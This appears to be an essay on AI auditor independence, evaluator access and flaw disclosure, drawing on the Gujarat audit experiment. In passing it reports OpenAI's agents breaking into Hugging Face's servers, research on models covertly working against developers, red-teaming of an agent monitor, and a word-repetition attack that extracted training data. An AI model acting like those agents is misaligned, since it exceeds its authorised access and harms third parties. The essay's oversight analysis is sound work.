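An auditor with access to a chatbot company's logs and staff still has to decide how hard to look and how plainly to report a failure. Under the auditee-pays model, the audited company chooses the auditor, pays it and decides whether to rehire it. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that they knew of no audit market that worked differently.

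### How the fee can bend a result

Suppose an audit firm makes a profit of $200,000 a year from a chatbot company and expects to keep the client for four more years, for a total of $800,000. It then finds that the chatbot omits the crisis line much more often than the company claims. If a blunt report would cut the chance of keeping the client from near certainty to one in two, it would cost the firm about $400,000 on average. A softened report would cost nothing unless somebody found out. Even with a $5 million penalty, the firm would lose less on average by softening the report unless the chance of discovery exceeded 8%.

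Few auditors would make this calculation consciously, and the company doesn't need to threaten anyone. Even so, an auditor might accept a doubtful explanation, test a smaller sample, or describe a serious fault as minor.

Letting companies choose and pay their auditors can also distort results when every auditor is honest. Suppose three audit firms apply slightly different standards, and each sincerely believes in its own. If companies know which firm is the most lenient, they will tend to hire it, and most published opinions will come from that firm. The strictest firm will have to relax its standards or find other work.

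Price competition also encourages less thorough audits. A company that only wants a certificate has no reason to pay for extra tests, so an auditor can win its business by skipping them and charging less.

### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested the effect of changing these incentives in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit yearly environmental audits since 1996. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and sends a report to the plant and the regulator.

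The regulator already certified auditors, required them to renew their certificates every two years, and could strike them off for false reports. No firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. But the plants hired and paid their auditors, and reported paying only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) per audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were apparently not taking all the measurements.

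Duflo and colleagues randomly chose about half of 473 plants for a reformed system, which ran for two years and changed four things:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
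4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end, the engineers also checked some of the plants that had stayed in the old system, whose auditors had not been warned that this might happen.

At plants in the old system, auditors reported that 7% of readings for suspended particles, an air pollutant, were above the legal limit, while the engineers found that 59% were. Auditors placed 73% of readings in the narrow band just below the limit, where a plant passes without its readings looking suspiciously low. The engineers placed 19% there. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings in the old system falsely showed compliance. The reform cut this share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

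Some firms worked in both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the reform, so the reform did more than attract better auditors.

The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the four economists' research network, gives the reduction as 28%. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the old system, and falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings.

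Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This makes sense because the regulator usually threatened to close plants that exceeded the limit more than tenfold, or cut off their electricity, but seldom did so to plants only slightly above it.

The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Auditors' reported readings rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers had no randomised comparison for it. They argue that the changes depend on one another. If a central fund paid auditors but plants still chose them, plants could shop for a lenient one. Higher pay without repeat checks could give auditors more money for the same false reports.

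In 2015, Gujarat's regulator introduced software that assigns auditors to plants at random across the state. According to J-PAL, the plants still pay, but at a fixed price. A company can therefore pay for its audit without choosing the auditor or negotiating the fee.

### How far Gujarat resembles AI

A chatbot company, like a textile plant in Gujarat, has reasons to prefer a lenient auditor. But no evidence suggests that AI auditors invent results on the scale seen there. The Gujarat regulator barely read the audit reports, whereas published reviews of AI models have more critical readers.

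Repeat checks would be harder for chatbots than for chimneys, where two teams can measure the same chimney ten days apart with the same equipment. A chatbot may have changed in that time, and clinicians often disagree about whether a reply was acceptable. A company could keep a copy of the audited version so a second team could repeat the tests. Even then, a bonus for agreement would work well only where the second result is close to the truth. For example, METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how it counted cheating. A bonus for matching another team's estimate would mostly have rewarded METR for guessing that team's counting rule.

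Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and several dozen audit firms, while only a few companies build the most advanced AI and few organisations can audit them. Auditors need time to learn how one of these companies works, so reassigning them by lottery every year would waste much of what they had learned. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complex work such as financial auditing, and that would presumably apply to AI audits too.

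Accurate reports changed the plants' behaviour because a regulator could act on them. An AI company that faces no consequences for poor audit results has much less reason to fix the problems the auditor found.

### Rating agencies and Enron's auditor

Like AI auditors, financial auditors and credit rating agencies judge complicated products for large clients. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans and paid rating agencies to grade the bundles. Scholl argues in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that if an agency's employee thought a bundle didn't deserve the top grade, the bank would go to a more compliant agency. The government had certified the agencies, but the penalties for bad ratings came years later and never threatened the agencies' survival.

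Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that support this account. Griffin and Tang found that an agency's internal surveillance team judged risky debt more accurately than its business team did, and that the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared the ratings that the same companies received from an agency they paid and from one that investors paid. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies appeared to have more business at stake.

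Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, lost its customers after the scandal. A bad reputation can destroy an auditor, but this happened too late to protect Enron's investors. Scholl adds that governments have since avoided putting large accounting firms out of business, for fear of leaving too few. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which followed the scandal, created a body to oversee auditors of public companies. It did not require companies to change auditors regularly, although three former heads of the US financial regulator had testified in favour of this.

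### Scholl and Freedman on a market of verifiers

Keller Scholl, an AI policy researcher, wrote his article in reply to Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom. Fathom proposes that government set the safety outcomes AI must achieve and license independent verifiers to check whether it does. Developers could choose to join, and those that earned a certificate would get some protection from lawsuits. A verifier that failed to uphold the standards could lose its licence. According to Scholl, Freedman hopes to separate technical facts from political choices and have verifiers compete to improve the science of testing.

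Freedman also recognises the conflict of interest. He told CNBC (2026) that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on the big AI companies for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". The dispute is over whether a licence would prevent this.

Scholl expects verifiers to enforce the legal minimum and compete for clients on speed and cost. Customers might not object, since much of the harm from an AI system's failure could fall on other people. A business may therefore prefer a system with a lenient verifier and more features. Someone who buys a building, by contrast, wants a strict fire code because the building could burn down with their property in it.

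Freedman's supporters could reply that the rating agencies were certified but not seriously supervised. In the earlier example, if a regulator rechecked enough audits to raise the chance of discovery to 20%, a soft report would cost the firm $1 million on average and a blunt one $400,000, so the firm would have a financial reason to be honest.

However, Gujarat's auditors could also lose their licences, and many filed false reports anyway. AI failures can be so rare that a lenient verifier looks as good as a strict one for years. If only three organisations hold licences, withdrawing one removes a third of the verifiers, so a regulator may hesitate, as governments have with accounting firms.

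Assigning verifiers at random would stop companies from shopping for a lenient one. Scholl objects that this would remove the competition that is supposed to improve the tests. That would be true if verifiers received the same work and pay regardless of quality. But a public body could give more assignments to verifiers whose findings held up under repeat checks, much as Gujarat paid accurate auditors more. Verifiers would then compete to satisfy the public body rather than the companies. Scholl's criticism is strong when developers choose their verifiers, but much weaker when a scheme combines licences with assignment and checks. The weak point of that scheme would be the quality of the checks, which is harder to ensure for chatbots than for chimney emissions.

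### Other ways to pay and choose

Several other arrangements could loosen the tie between auditor and client, and each leaves some pressure in place.

| Arrangement | What improves | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fees | No single company pays its own auditor | Companies may still choose lenient auditors or leave a voluntary pool |
| Assignment by a public body | Companies can't shop for an auditor | Officials may lack expertise or face political pressure |
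| Philanthropic funding | Auditors don't need fees from companies | Donors have interests too, and auditors still need access |
| Insurers choose and pay | The payer loses money if the auditor misses a costly risk | Insurers care mainly about harms they cover |
| Cooling-off periods | Auditors can't expect a job or contract from the company soon afterwards | Auditors may still want the next audit |

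A pooled audit fund works best when companies can't leave it. If one company supplies half the money in a voluntary pool, it can halve the budget by withdrawing after a critical report. A compulsory levy would prevent this and could also pay for public assignment of auditors, which an expert panel in California has asked the state to consider.

Philanthropic money suits work that no company would commission, such as developing new tests or investigating an incident that embarrasses the whole industry. It is less well suited to routine audits of hundreds of products, because donors would be paying for something profitable companies could afford.

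Like the investors who paid the rating agency in Strobl and Xia's study, an insurer bears losses that an accurate opinion could help it avoid. But insurers also compete for customers, and they can win them by asking fewer questions.

An evaluator who hopes to join a chatbot company next year has a reason to be agreeable even if a charity pays for the audit. Cooling-off periods address this by banning such moves for a set time. A long ban would do harm in a small field, because the people best able to audit AI companies are often those who could work for them. Short bans that cover only the companies an evaluator has examined would do less harm.

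### Evaluators' money in 2026

METR has gone furthest in refusing companies' money. It says that donations and a small contract from the European AI Office fund its work, and that it can't accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies. It does not accept payment for risk assessments, and CNBC reports that it took none from OpenAI for helping investigate how the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. METR also reviewed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 without pay, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide.

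METR's budget is growing quickly. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024.

Not everyone accepts that this makes METR independent. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, point to METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. A ban on employees' donations doesn't fully address concerns about investors or personal connections. METR also uses a significant amount of free computing credit from AI companies, which saves it money even though it isn't a fee.

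The greater difficulty is that METR needs companies to give it access. In its 2026 report on several companies, METR acknowledged that this affected the project's design and some of its own judgements. It let companies withdraw silently, objected to relatively few redactions, and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stood by its conclusions, and most careful authors would leave out a claim they couldn't defend. But readers can't tell how an evaluator that didn't depend on companies for access would have handled the borderline cases.

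Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them, according to CalMatters. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, has heard the same from evaluators. An auditor funded by donations instead of fees doesn't risk losing income if it displeases a company, but it still risks losing access. Only a right to inspect that doesn't depend on the company's goodwill would remove both risks.

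In September 2026 Anthropic chose Accenture, a consulting company, to supply embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with nearly the same access as an employee. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes work that includes attacking models, testing safeguards and assessing whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, though it says funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years.

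Anthropic and Accenture were already business partners, having announced a joint business group built around Claude in December 2025. Anthropic (2025) said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. Accenture had revenue of about $70 billion in its 2025 financial year, so it could survive the loss of one evaluation contract more easily than a small audit firm could. But a damaging report on Claude might hurt Accenture's business of helping clients use it. This conflict of interest would remain even if a public fund paid for the evaluations.

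None of this shows that Accenture's evaluators will be lenient. Faculty, the specialist AI business leading the work, had already tested models for leading AI companies, and Anthropic plans to bring in other evaluators. If several teams examine the same systems and can compare results, leniency by one will be easier to notice. But Accenture is still a paid contractor, and calling its evaluation third-party would overstate its independence.

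On the day Anthropic announced the deal, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter on embedded evaluators. The number of signatories later passed 200. The signatories want evaluators that AI companies neither own nor govern, that have no other significant business with those companies, and that accept no payment or reward that depends on their findings.

Anthropic's direct payment could satisfy these conditions if the amount doesn't depend on what Accenture finds. The joint business group is much harder to reconcile with the rule on other commercial business. The payment rule also doesn't prevent a company from paying a fixed fee and then declining to renew the contract after a critical report. When companies pay their own auditors, the pressure on the auditor usually comes from this risk of losing the contract, so the signatories' conditions would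 need a rule about who decides on renewal.

### Too few qualified auditors

Strict rules on independence would exclude many organisations that could do audits. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator, has grown from eight employees to about 30 this year, according to CNBC. Accenture has about 799,000 people, though presumably few of them specialise in AI safety. If the open letter's conditions became law now, small non-profits might have to examine every leading company by themselves.

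Auditing a chatbot also requires a wider range of skills than most evaluators have. Guidelines from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, call for expertise in privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, bias and physical safety. A team skilled at testing whether a model can break into a server may have nobody who can judge the model's replies to a suicidal teenager.

If companies need an audit, a shortage of auditors should help the auditors, because a company with few alternatives can't easily replace a strict one. While audits remain voluntary, a company that dislikes every available auditor can choose not to have an audit.

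A shortage of auditors also makes these remedies less effective. In Gujarat, more auditors volunteered for the reformed system than it needed, so the researchers could assign them at random and still have others to check their work. If only two organisations can examine a frontier company, and one is its business partner, random assignment offers no real choice. Governments would therefore need to fund training and new audit teams before, or at the same time as, they impose strict rules on who may audit. Until then, a regulator could let auditors with commercial ties do some of the work if they disclose those ties and an unconnected team repeats a sample of their tests.

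## Access, publication rights and legal protection for outside testers

Even an evaluator who takes no money from a chatbot company needs the company's permission to read its logs, and that permission comes with conditions. A contract sets the conditions for evaluators the company invites. Everyone else tests under the terms of service they accepted when they opened an account.

### The Hugging Face investigation

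In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two safety non-profits, examine its internal records of the attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that they found gaps in the data and spent six days there over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, so a report written on the original schedule would have relied on less complete evidence.

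Six days also wasn't enough time to read everything. METR and Redwood acknowledged that they had handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

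While OpenAI was still dealing with the attack, METR published its view of what outsiders need in order to investigate such an incident. According to The Decoder, the list includes running every model involved, trying to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, seeing complete transcripts and interviewing staff. METR thought a full investigation could take weeks or months, so by that standard six days allowed only a first look.

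OpenAI redacted non-public information from the published report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. They added that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had shaped some of their choices in drafting, editing and redacting. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but a reader can't tell which changes of emphasis made the report clearer and which were meant to avoid deterring developers.

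### What the 2026 contracts allow

METR and Redwood also tried a different arrangement at OpenAI that summer. From 21 July to 11 August, each sent one researcher to attack the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. The researchers found faults that OpenAI says it has patched, though they had not verified the fixes, according to CNA. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. METR had reported in March that one of its employees spent three weeks on a similar exercise at Anthropic.

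Both companies then signed longer agreements. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms Anthropic announced on 15 October. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, and the newsletter thezvi quotes much of that announcement and of Apollo's terms. The table compares the five arrangements whose terms are the most detailed.

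| Arrangement | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI (two people, three weeks) | Code, documents and some technical staff; on site, with an escort and OpenAI's devices | A broad summary; OpenAI could redact it, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose the redactions |
| METR at Anthropic (six people) | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's risk assessment teams see them; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Findings without Anthropic's approval; narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
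| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter of a risk report on chemical and biological weapons | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo at OpenAI (six people, four months) | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material, and Apollo can explain their effect |
| Transluce at OpenAI (six weeks) | Selected models, alignment tests with their results, and safety documents | Nothing public about models that only OpenAI uses |

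Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish. Those in the middle tier have more access and can publish without permission, subject to redactions that they may challenge publicly. METR, so far the only evaluator in the top tier, has the same publication rights as the middle tier but much more access. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access after its current review.

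OpenAI gave each of its four assessors a separate subject. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Transluce will check the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results, and can choose what to look for in it. Goodfire will analyse models' internal activity, but mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. thezvi compares Goodfire's role to contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion.

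METR has very different terms at two companies, each of which decided how much to show it. The difference can't be due to fees, because METR takes no payment for its risk assessments.

### How much assurance each arrangement can give

The summer pilot gave two researchers unusually deep access to one system, so they could say a lot about how it resisted attack as it stood on 21 July. Three weeks of work on one system would support any wider claim about OpenAI at AAL-1 at most, the lowest of Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels, at which the auditor mostly trusts the company.

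METR's position at Anthropic could support AAL-2, which requires comparing written policies with what staff do. Six people with access to internal systems can do that. AAL-3 would take several years and require white-box access to every model, and an auditor probably could not have such access while the models' architecture stays off limits.

The exclusion of customer data is a bigger handicap for assessing a chatbot's everyday safety than for assessing the risk of losing control of AI systems, which was METR's main interest. Without access to real conversations, METR can't draw a random sample of them to measure how often Claude fails users in distress. A parent who reads that METR has "employee-level access" to Anthropic might reasonably assume that somebody has checked the conversations too.

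Apollo's four-month engagement, with access to training data and model checkpoints (copies saved at stages of training), appears to fit AAL-2 in length and access. But an AAL-2 conclusion assumes that the parts an auditor samples are typical of the rest, which is hard to justify when OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may interview and can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. METR's study at OpenAI might reach AAL-2 for a single training run. Transluce's six-week assessment and SecureBio's review of a chapter fit AAL-1. Goodfire's work doesn't belong on the scale unless it ends in an opinion about a claim.

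Four narrow assessments also don't show that OpenAI as a whole is safe. As thezvi points out, none of the four checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. All four could have good results even if a team elsewhere in the company skipped a required test.

### Who controls the published report

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" within days. Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. One of the two said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that this account didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and that the evaluators it already knew controlled their own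 methods and conclusions. OpenAI said it sought only the redaction of confidential information, not approval over the full text.

A company's right to redact an evaluator's report can range from nearly harmless to nearly a veto, depending on what the company may remove. Suppose an evaluator finds that a company's crisis filter was off for eleven days because of a faulty setting in a particular component. Readers lose little if the company removes the component's name, but they can't judge how serious the failure was if it removes "eleven days". With a general right of approval, the company could remove the whole sentence without anyone outside knowing that it had existed.

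It therefore helps a lot if evaluators can say what kind of information was redacted. METR opened its report on four companies in early 2026 by stating that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, nobody had redacted anything important to its conclusions. METR also comments on the redactions when it reviews Anthropic's risk reports. If evaluators always make such a statement when they can, its absence becomes a warning. Readers couldn't rely on that warning in the summer pilot, because METR and Redwood couldn't have revealed an important redaction on their own. They did say that they expected more transparency in future, and that the pilot was never meant to make OpenAI's monitoring fully transparent to the public.

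Apollo's terms at OpenAI are better in this respect. OpenAI can't request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way.

If, for example, an engineer tells Apollo that nobody reads monitoring alerts at weekends, Apollo might confirm this by checking when staff opened the alerts. If it can't, it must ask OpenAI to confirm the claim. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This rule reasonably protects OpenAI from gossip and honest mistakes. But when Apollo asks for confirmation, OpenAI learns that somebody has talked about weekend alerts, and because it chose the people Apollo could interview, it may quickly guess who.

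### Whether OpenAI has kept Altman's promise

On 12 September, Altman said that OpenAI would match Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators and give them "employee-like access". Many safety researchers think the November agreements fall well short of this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, where staff discuss their work. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

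Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, makes much the same criticism. It cites a footnote in OpenAI's announcement, where OpenAI conceded that METR's study would be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed in October. METR had wanted to survey misaligned behaviour broadly, ideally with the access to code and infrastructure that an employee studying the same questions would have.

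OpenAI answers that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It says assessors can ask to talk to people who aren't on the list, and that it gives them "deep access" to the tools and models that matter most for the claims under review. The announcement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* links the programme to the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from September. According to thezvi, the announcement doesn't mention Altman's promise.

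"Employee-like" has no agreed meaning, and few employees can see everything at a company of OpenAI's size. But an ordinary employee can message a colleague without asking permission and usually stays longer than six weeks, so on any natural reading the November terms don't keep the promise. OpenAI calls this a first phase and intends to have Transluce back in early 2027 with broader access, so the terms don't prove that it has abandoned the promise. The lack of standards is a weak excuse, because Anthropic had none to follow when it gave METR much more access a month earlier.

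### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Evaluators learn a lot from employees who are willing to talk, so what happens to those employees matters. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He said that "talking to METR was my job" in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes he was really fired for repeatedly warning that the industry is losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said he was told that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, with the implication that he had leaked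 intellectual property, which he denies. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three fired researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety bodies that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

OpenAI's research leaders gave a different account on 9 October. They said an internal investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and had uncovered a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. They also said OpenAI doesn't dismiss people for raising safety concerns and remained committed to embedding outside assessors. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reproduces the statement, which gives no details of what the three did. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi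 reports that OpenAI also said the misconduct went further than sharing information with an outside evaluator.

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from the published evidence which of these accounts is right, and they may conflict less than they seem to. Someone whose job is to help investigators could break an information policy in good faith, and a manager who already found him troublesome could enforce that policy strictly. OpenAI may have good reasons to keep personnel matters private, but it is asking the public to trust its account of people who worked on outside scrutiny of the company.

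The dispute can discourage other staff from speaking openly, whoever is right. According to CNBC, Balesni wrote on X that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their phones for messages to outsiders. This is a second-hand account from a party to the dispute, but the fear is understandable. Engineers who don't know which sentence Korbak lost his job over will probably say less to the next evaluator.

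A written rule about what employees may tell evaluators would help everyone. OpenAI's approved list is a crude version of one, since people on it at least know they are allowed to talk. Anthropic instead encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

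### Security reasons for limits

AI companies have valuable proprietary information, and they worry that an evaluator might take it to a competitor. Reuters reports that they have discussed having employees observe evaluators at work and barring people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

An evaluator that works with several companies is also an attractive target for thieves. METR (2026) allows only approved devices to access most of its services, and lets its researchers read transcripts only from models they are authorised to see. Even so, it had two notable security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public infrastructure systematically. METR believes they reached no sensitive information in either case. Given these incidents, a company could reasonably want to keep its training code on its own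 machines.

Some limits address this risk without restricting what an evaluator can see. Evaluators can work on company devices that never leave the building, which makes theft harder, and the public report can leave out the details of an unpatched fault. Escorts are more of a problem. They can protect the company's files by watching over a laptop, but their presence in an interview can also keep an employee from saying things that would hurt the company. METR's October proposal asked for private staff interviews, perhaps for this reason, which is in any case the best argument for them.

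A rule against working at two companies could do serious damage in such a small field. If it applied to whole organisations, METR would have to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI, and nobody with deep access to one could recognise the same fault at the other. A time-limited rule for individuals would do much less harm. It is hard to find any security reason for letting a company hide the fact that it made redactions, because an evaluator can say "we removed a measurement that affects our second conclusion" without revealing the measurement.

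### Testing without an invitation

Most people who test chatbots have no contract with the company. They open ordinary user accounts and try to get around the safeguards, which the terms they agreed to typically forbid. The company's abuse detection can't easily distinguish a psychologist testing replies to suicidal users from someone looking for instructions, because both send a lot of alarming messages.

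An account ban can ruin a study even without legal action. Suppose a researcher plans 500 test conversations about self-harm but loses the account after 60, with no failures so far. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the failure rate is 5%, whereas completing all 500 without a failure could have lowered it to 0.6%. The sample is probably also skewed, because the most alarming conversations are the most likely to trigger a ban and so be missing from the results.

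The legal risk is harder to estimate, which is part of why it deters testers. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it an offence to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access, and in some cases it also lets companies sue. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are closed to them, but not when they misuse parts that are open to them. A tester who asks a chatbot forbidden questions from a valid account is therefore probably safe from prosecution, but the law is less clear about one who opens a second account after a ban.

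In 2022, the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't stop companies from suing for breach of contract. It also concerns security flaws, and it isn't clear that a chatbot's flattery of a delusional user counts as one. In 2024, the US Copyright Office recommended against exempting research on AI trustworthiness from the ban on circumventing copyright locks, largely because the obstacles researchers described came from companies' control over their platforms rather than from the ban.

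Graduate students can't easily hire a lawyer to advise them on chatbot testing, and their university's lawyers may prefer that they choose another topic, even though a confident lawyer might conclude from the points above that most such testing is legal.

### What a safe harbour would and would not protect

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argues that fear of bans and lawsuits discourages people from testing AI systems and publishing what they find. It proposes that developers offer a legal safe harbour, promising not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow the company's disclosure rules, and a technical safe harbour, promising not to close those researchers' accounts for that testing.

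A company gives up very little protection by promising not to sue researchers, because the promise makes no difference to a criminal who wants to misuse its chatbot. The company can also set conditions, such as reporting the flaw promptly, taking no more of other people's data than is needed to prove the flaw, and not demanding money for silence.

The technical promise, not to close researchers' accounts, carries more risk because an attacker could claim to be doing research until he had what he wanted. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues suggest that companies could let a trusted outside body, such as a university, vouch for researchers, or could offer a transparent appeal to people who lose their accounts. Vouching works well for academics but badly for amateurs, who may be the ones to notice something new. Anyone can use an appeal, but only after losing access. It would make sense to offer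 both and reserve the strongest protection for people with verified identities.

Neither promise would fully protect a tester, because a company can't bind prosecutors, foreign courts or the owner of a website that the chatbot's agent damages during a test. A safe harbour also wouldn't give testers any new access. It lets them use the ordinary product without fear, which helps them check claims that a contest or an output-only audit can settle, but not claims about logs, records or unreleased models.

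OpenAI changed its terms after seeing an early draft of the proposal. It extended its legal safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety, although Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues thought the scope remained ambiguous. Anthropic's invitation-only bounty for model safety, by contrast, does not cover uninvited testers, so their position varies between companies and sometimes between two pages on the same company's website. If the companies had accepted the attorneys general's demand that academics and civil society groups be able to test without retaliation, that would have settled the matter for about thirteen of them.

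### From the finder to the developer to the public

Even testers who aren't afraid to report a flaw need somewhere to send the report. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for AI flaw reports, disclosure programmes at each developer that accept more than security bugs, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone a flaw affects.

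Suppose a user finds that a chatbot leaves out the crisis line when a message is written in slang. A useful report would give the product and version, the date, the exact messages and the number of tries. A failure rate, such as 12 of 40 attempts, would let the developer check whether a fix worked, which is not possible with a single screenshot. The developer would acknowledge the report, try to reproduce the failure, and tell the user whether it plans to fix it. The user would publish the finding after the fix or after an agreed deadline.

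Security researchers often give a software company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, and some have applied this deadline to chatbots. In July 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues discovered that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word forever could make it output text from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI at the end of August and published *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* 90 days later.

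The delay made sense there because anyone who knew the trick could have used it to extract personal data. It makes much less sense for the missing crisis line, because no attacker benefits from knowing that slang defeats the safeguard, and a parent or a school might want to know at once. For flaws that hurt the person typing, a few days' notice to the developer would usually be enough. But a message that reliably extracts instructions for a biological weapon from several companies' models may never be safe to publish in full, even after one of the companies has fixed the flaw.

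Different companies' models can also share flaws. Attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 in the 2026 agent competition often worked on the other models too, so someone who reported them only to Anthropic would have left the rest exposed. A shared reporting system could alert all the companies, but it would also hold working attacks on every major chatbot. Somebody would have to guard these at least as carefully as METR guards its transcripts, and every extra recipient would make a leak more likely.

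Someone has to read the reports, and the panel at DEF CON 2024 had to send back most of those it received. If one in a million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users filed a report, OpenAI would receive 1,200 a week. At 20 minutes each, reading them would take 400 hours, or the full-time work of ten people, not counting the time needed to fix any problems. A company with OpenAI's revenue can afford ten people. A small maker of companion chatbots would receive fewer reports but may have no one assigned to read them. A finder who gets no answer by the deadline should be free to publish without the company's help.

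## Laws on AI auditors and the record of compulsory audits

In nearly all the arrangements described so far, AI companies decided whether outsiders could inspect them, but a law can make inspection compulsory. Illinois will require yearly audits of the largest AI developers from 2028, and California has begun to regulate AI auditors. No audits have taken place under either state's rules yet, but New York City has required audits of hiring software since 2023, with poor results.

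### New York City's audits of hiring software

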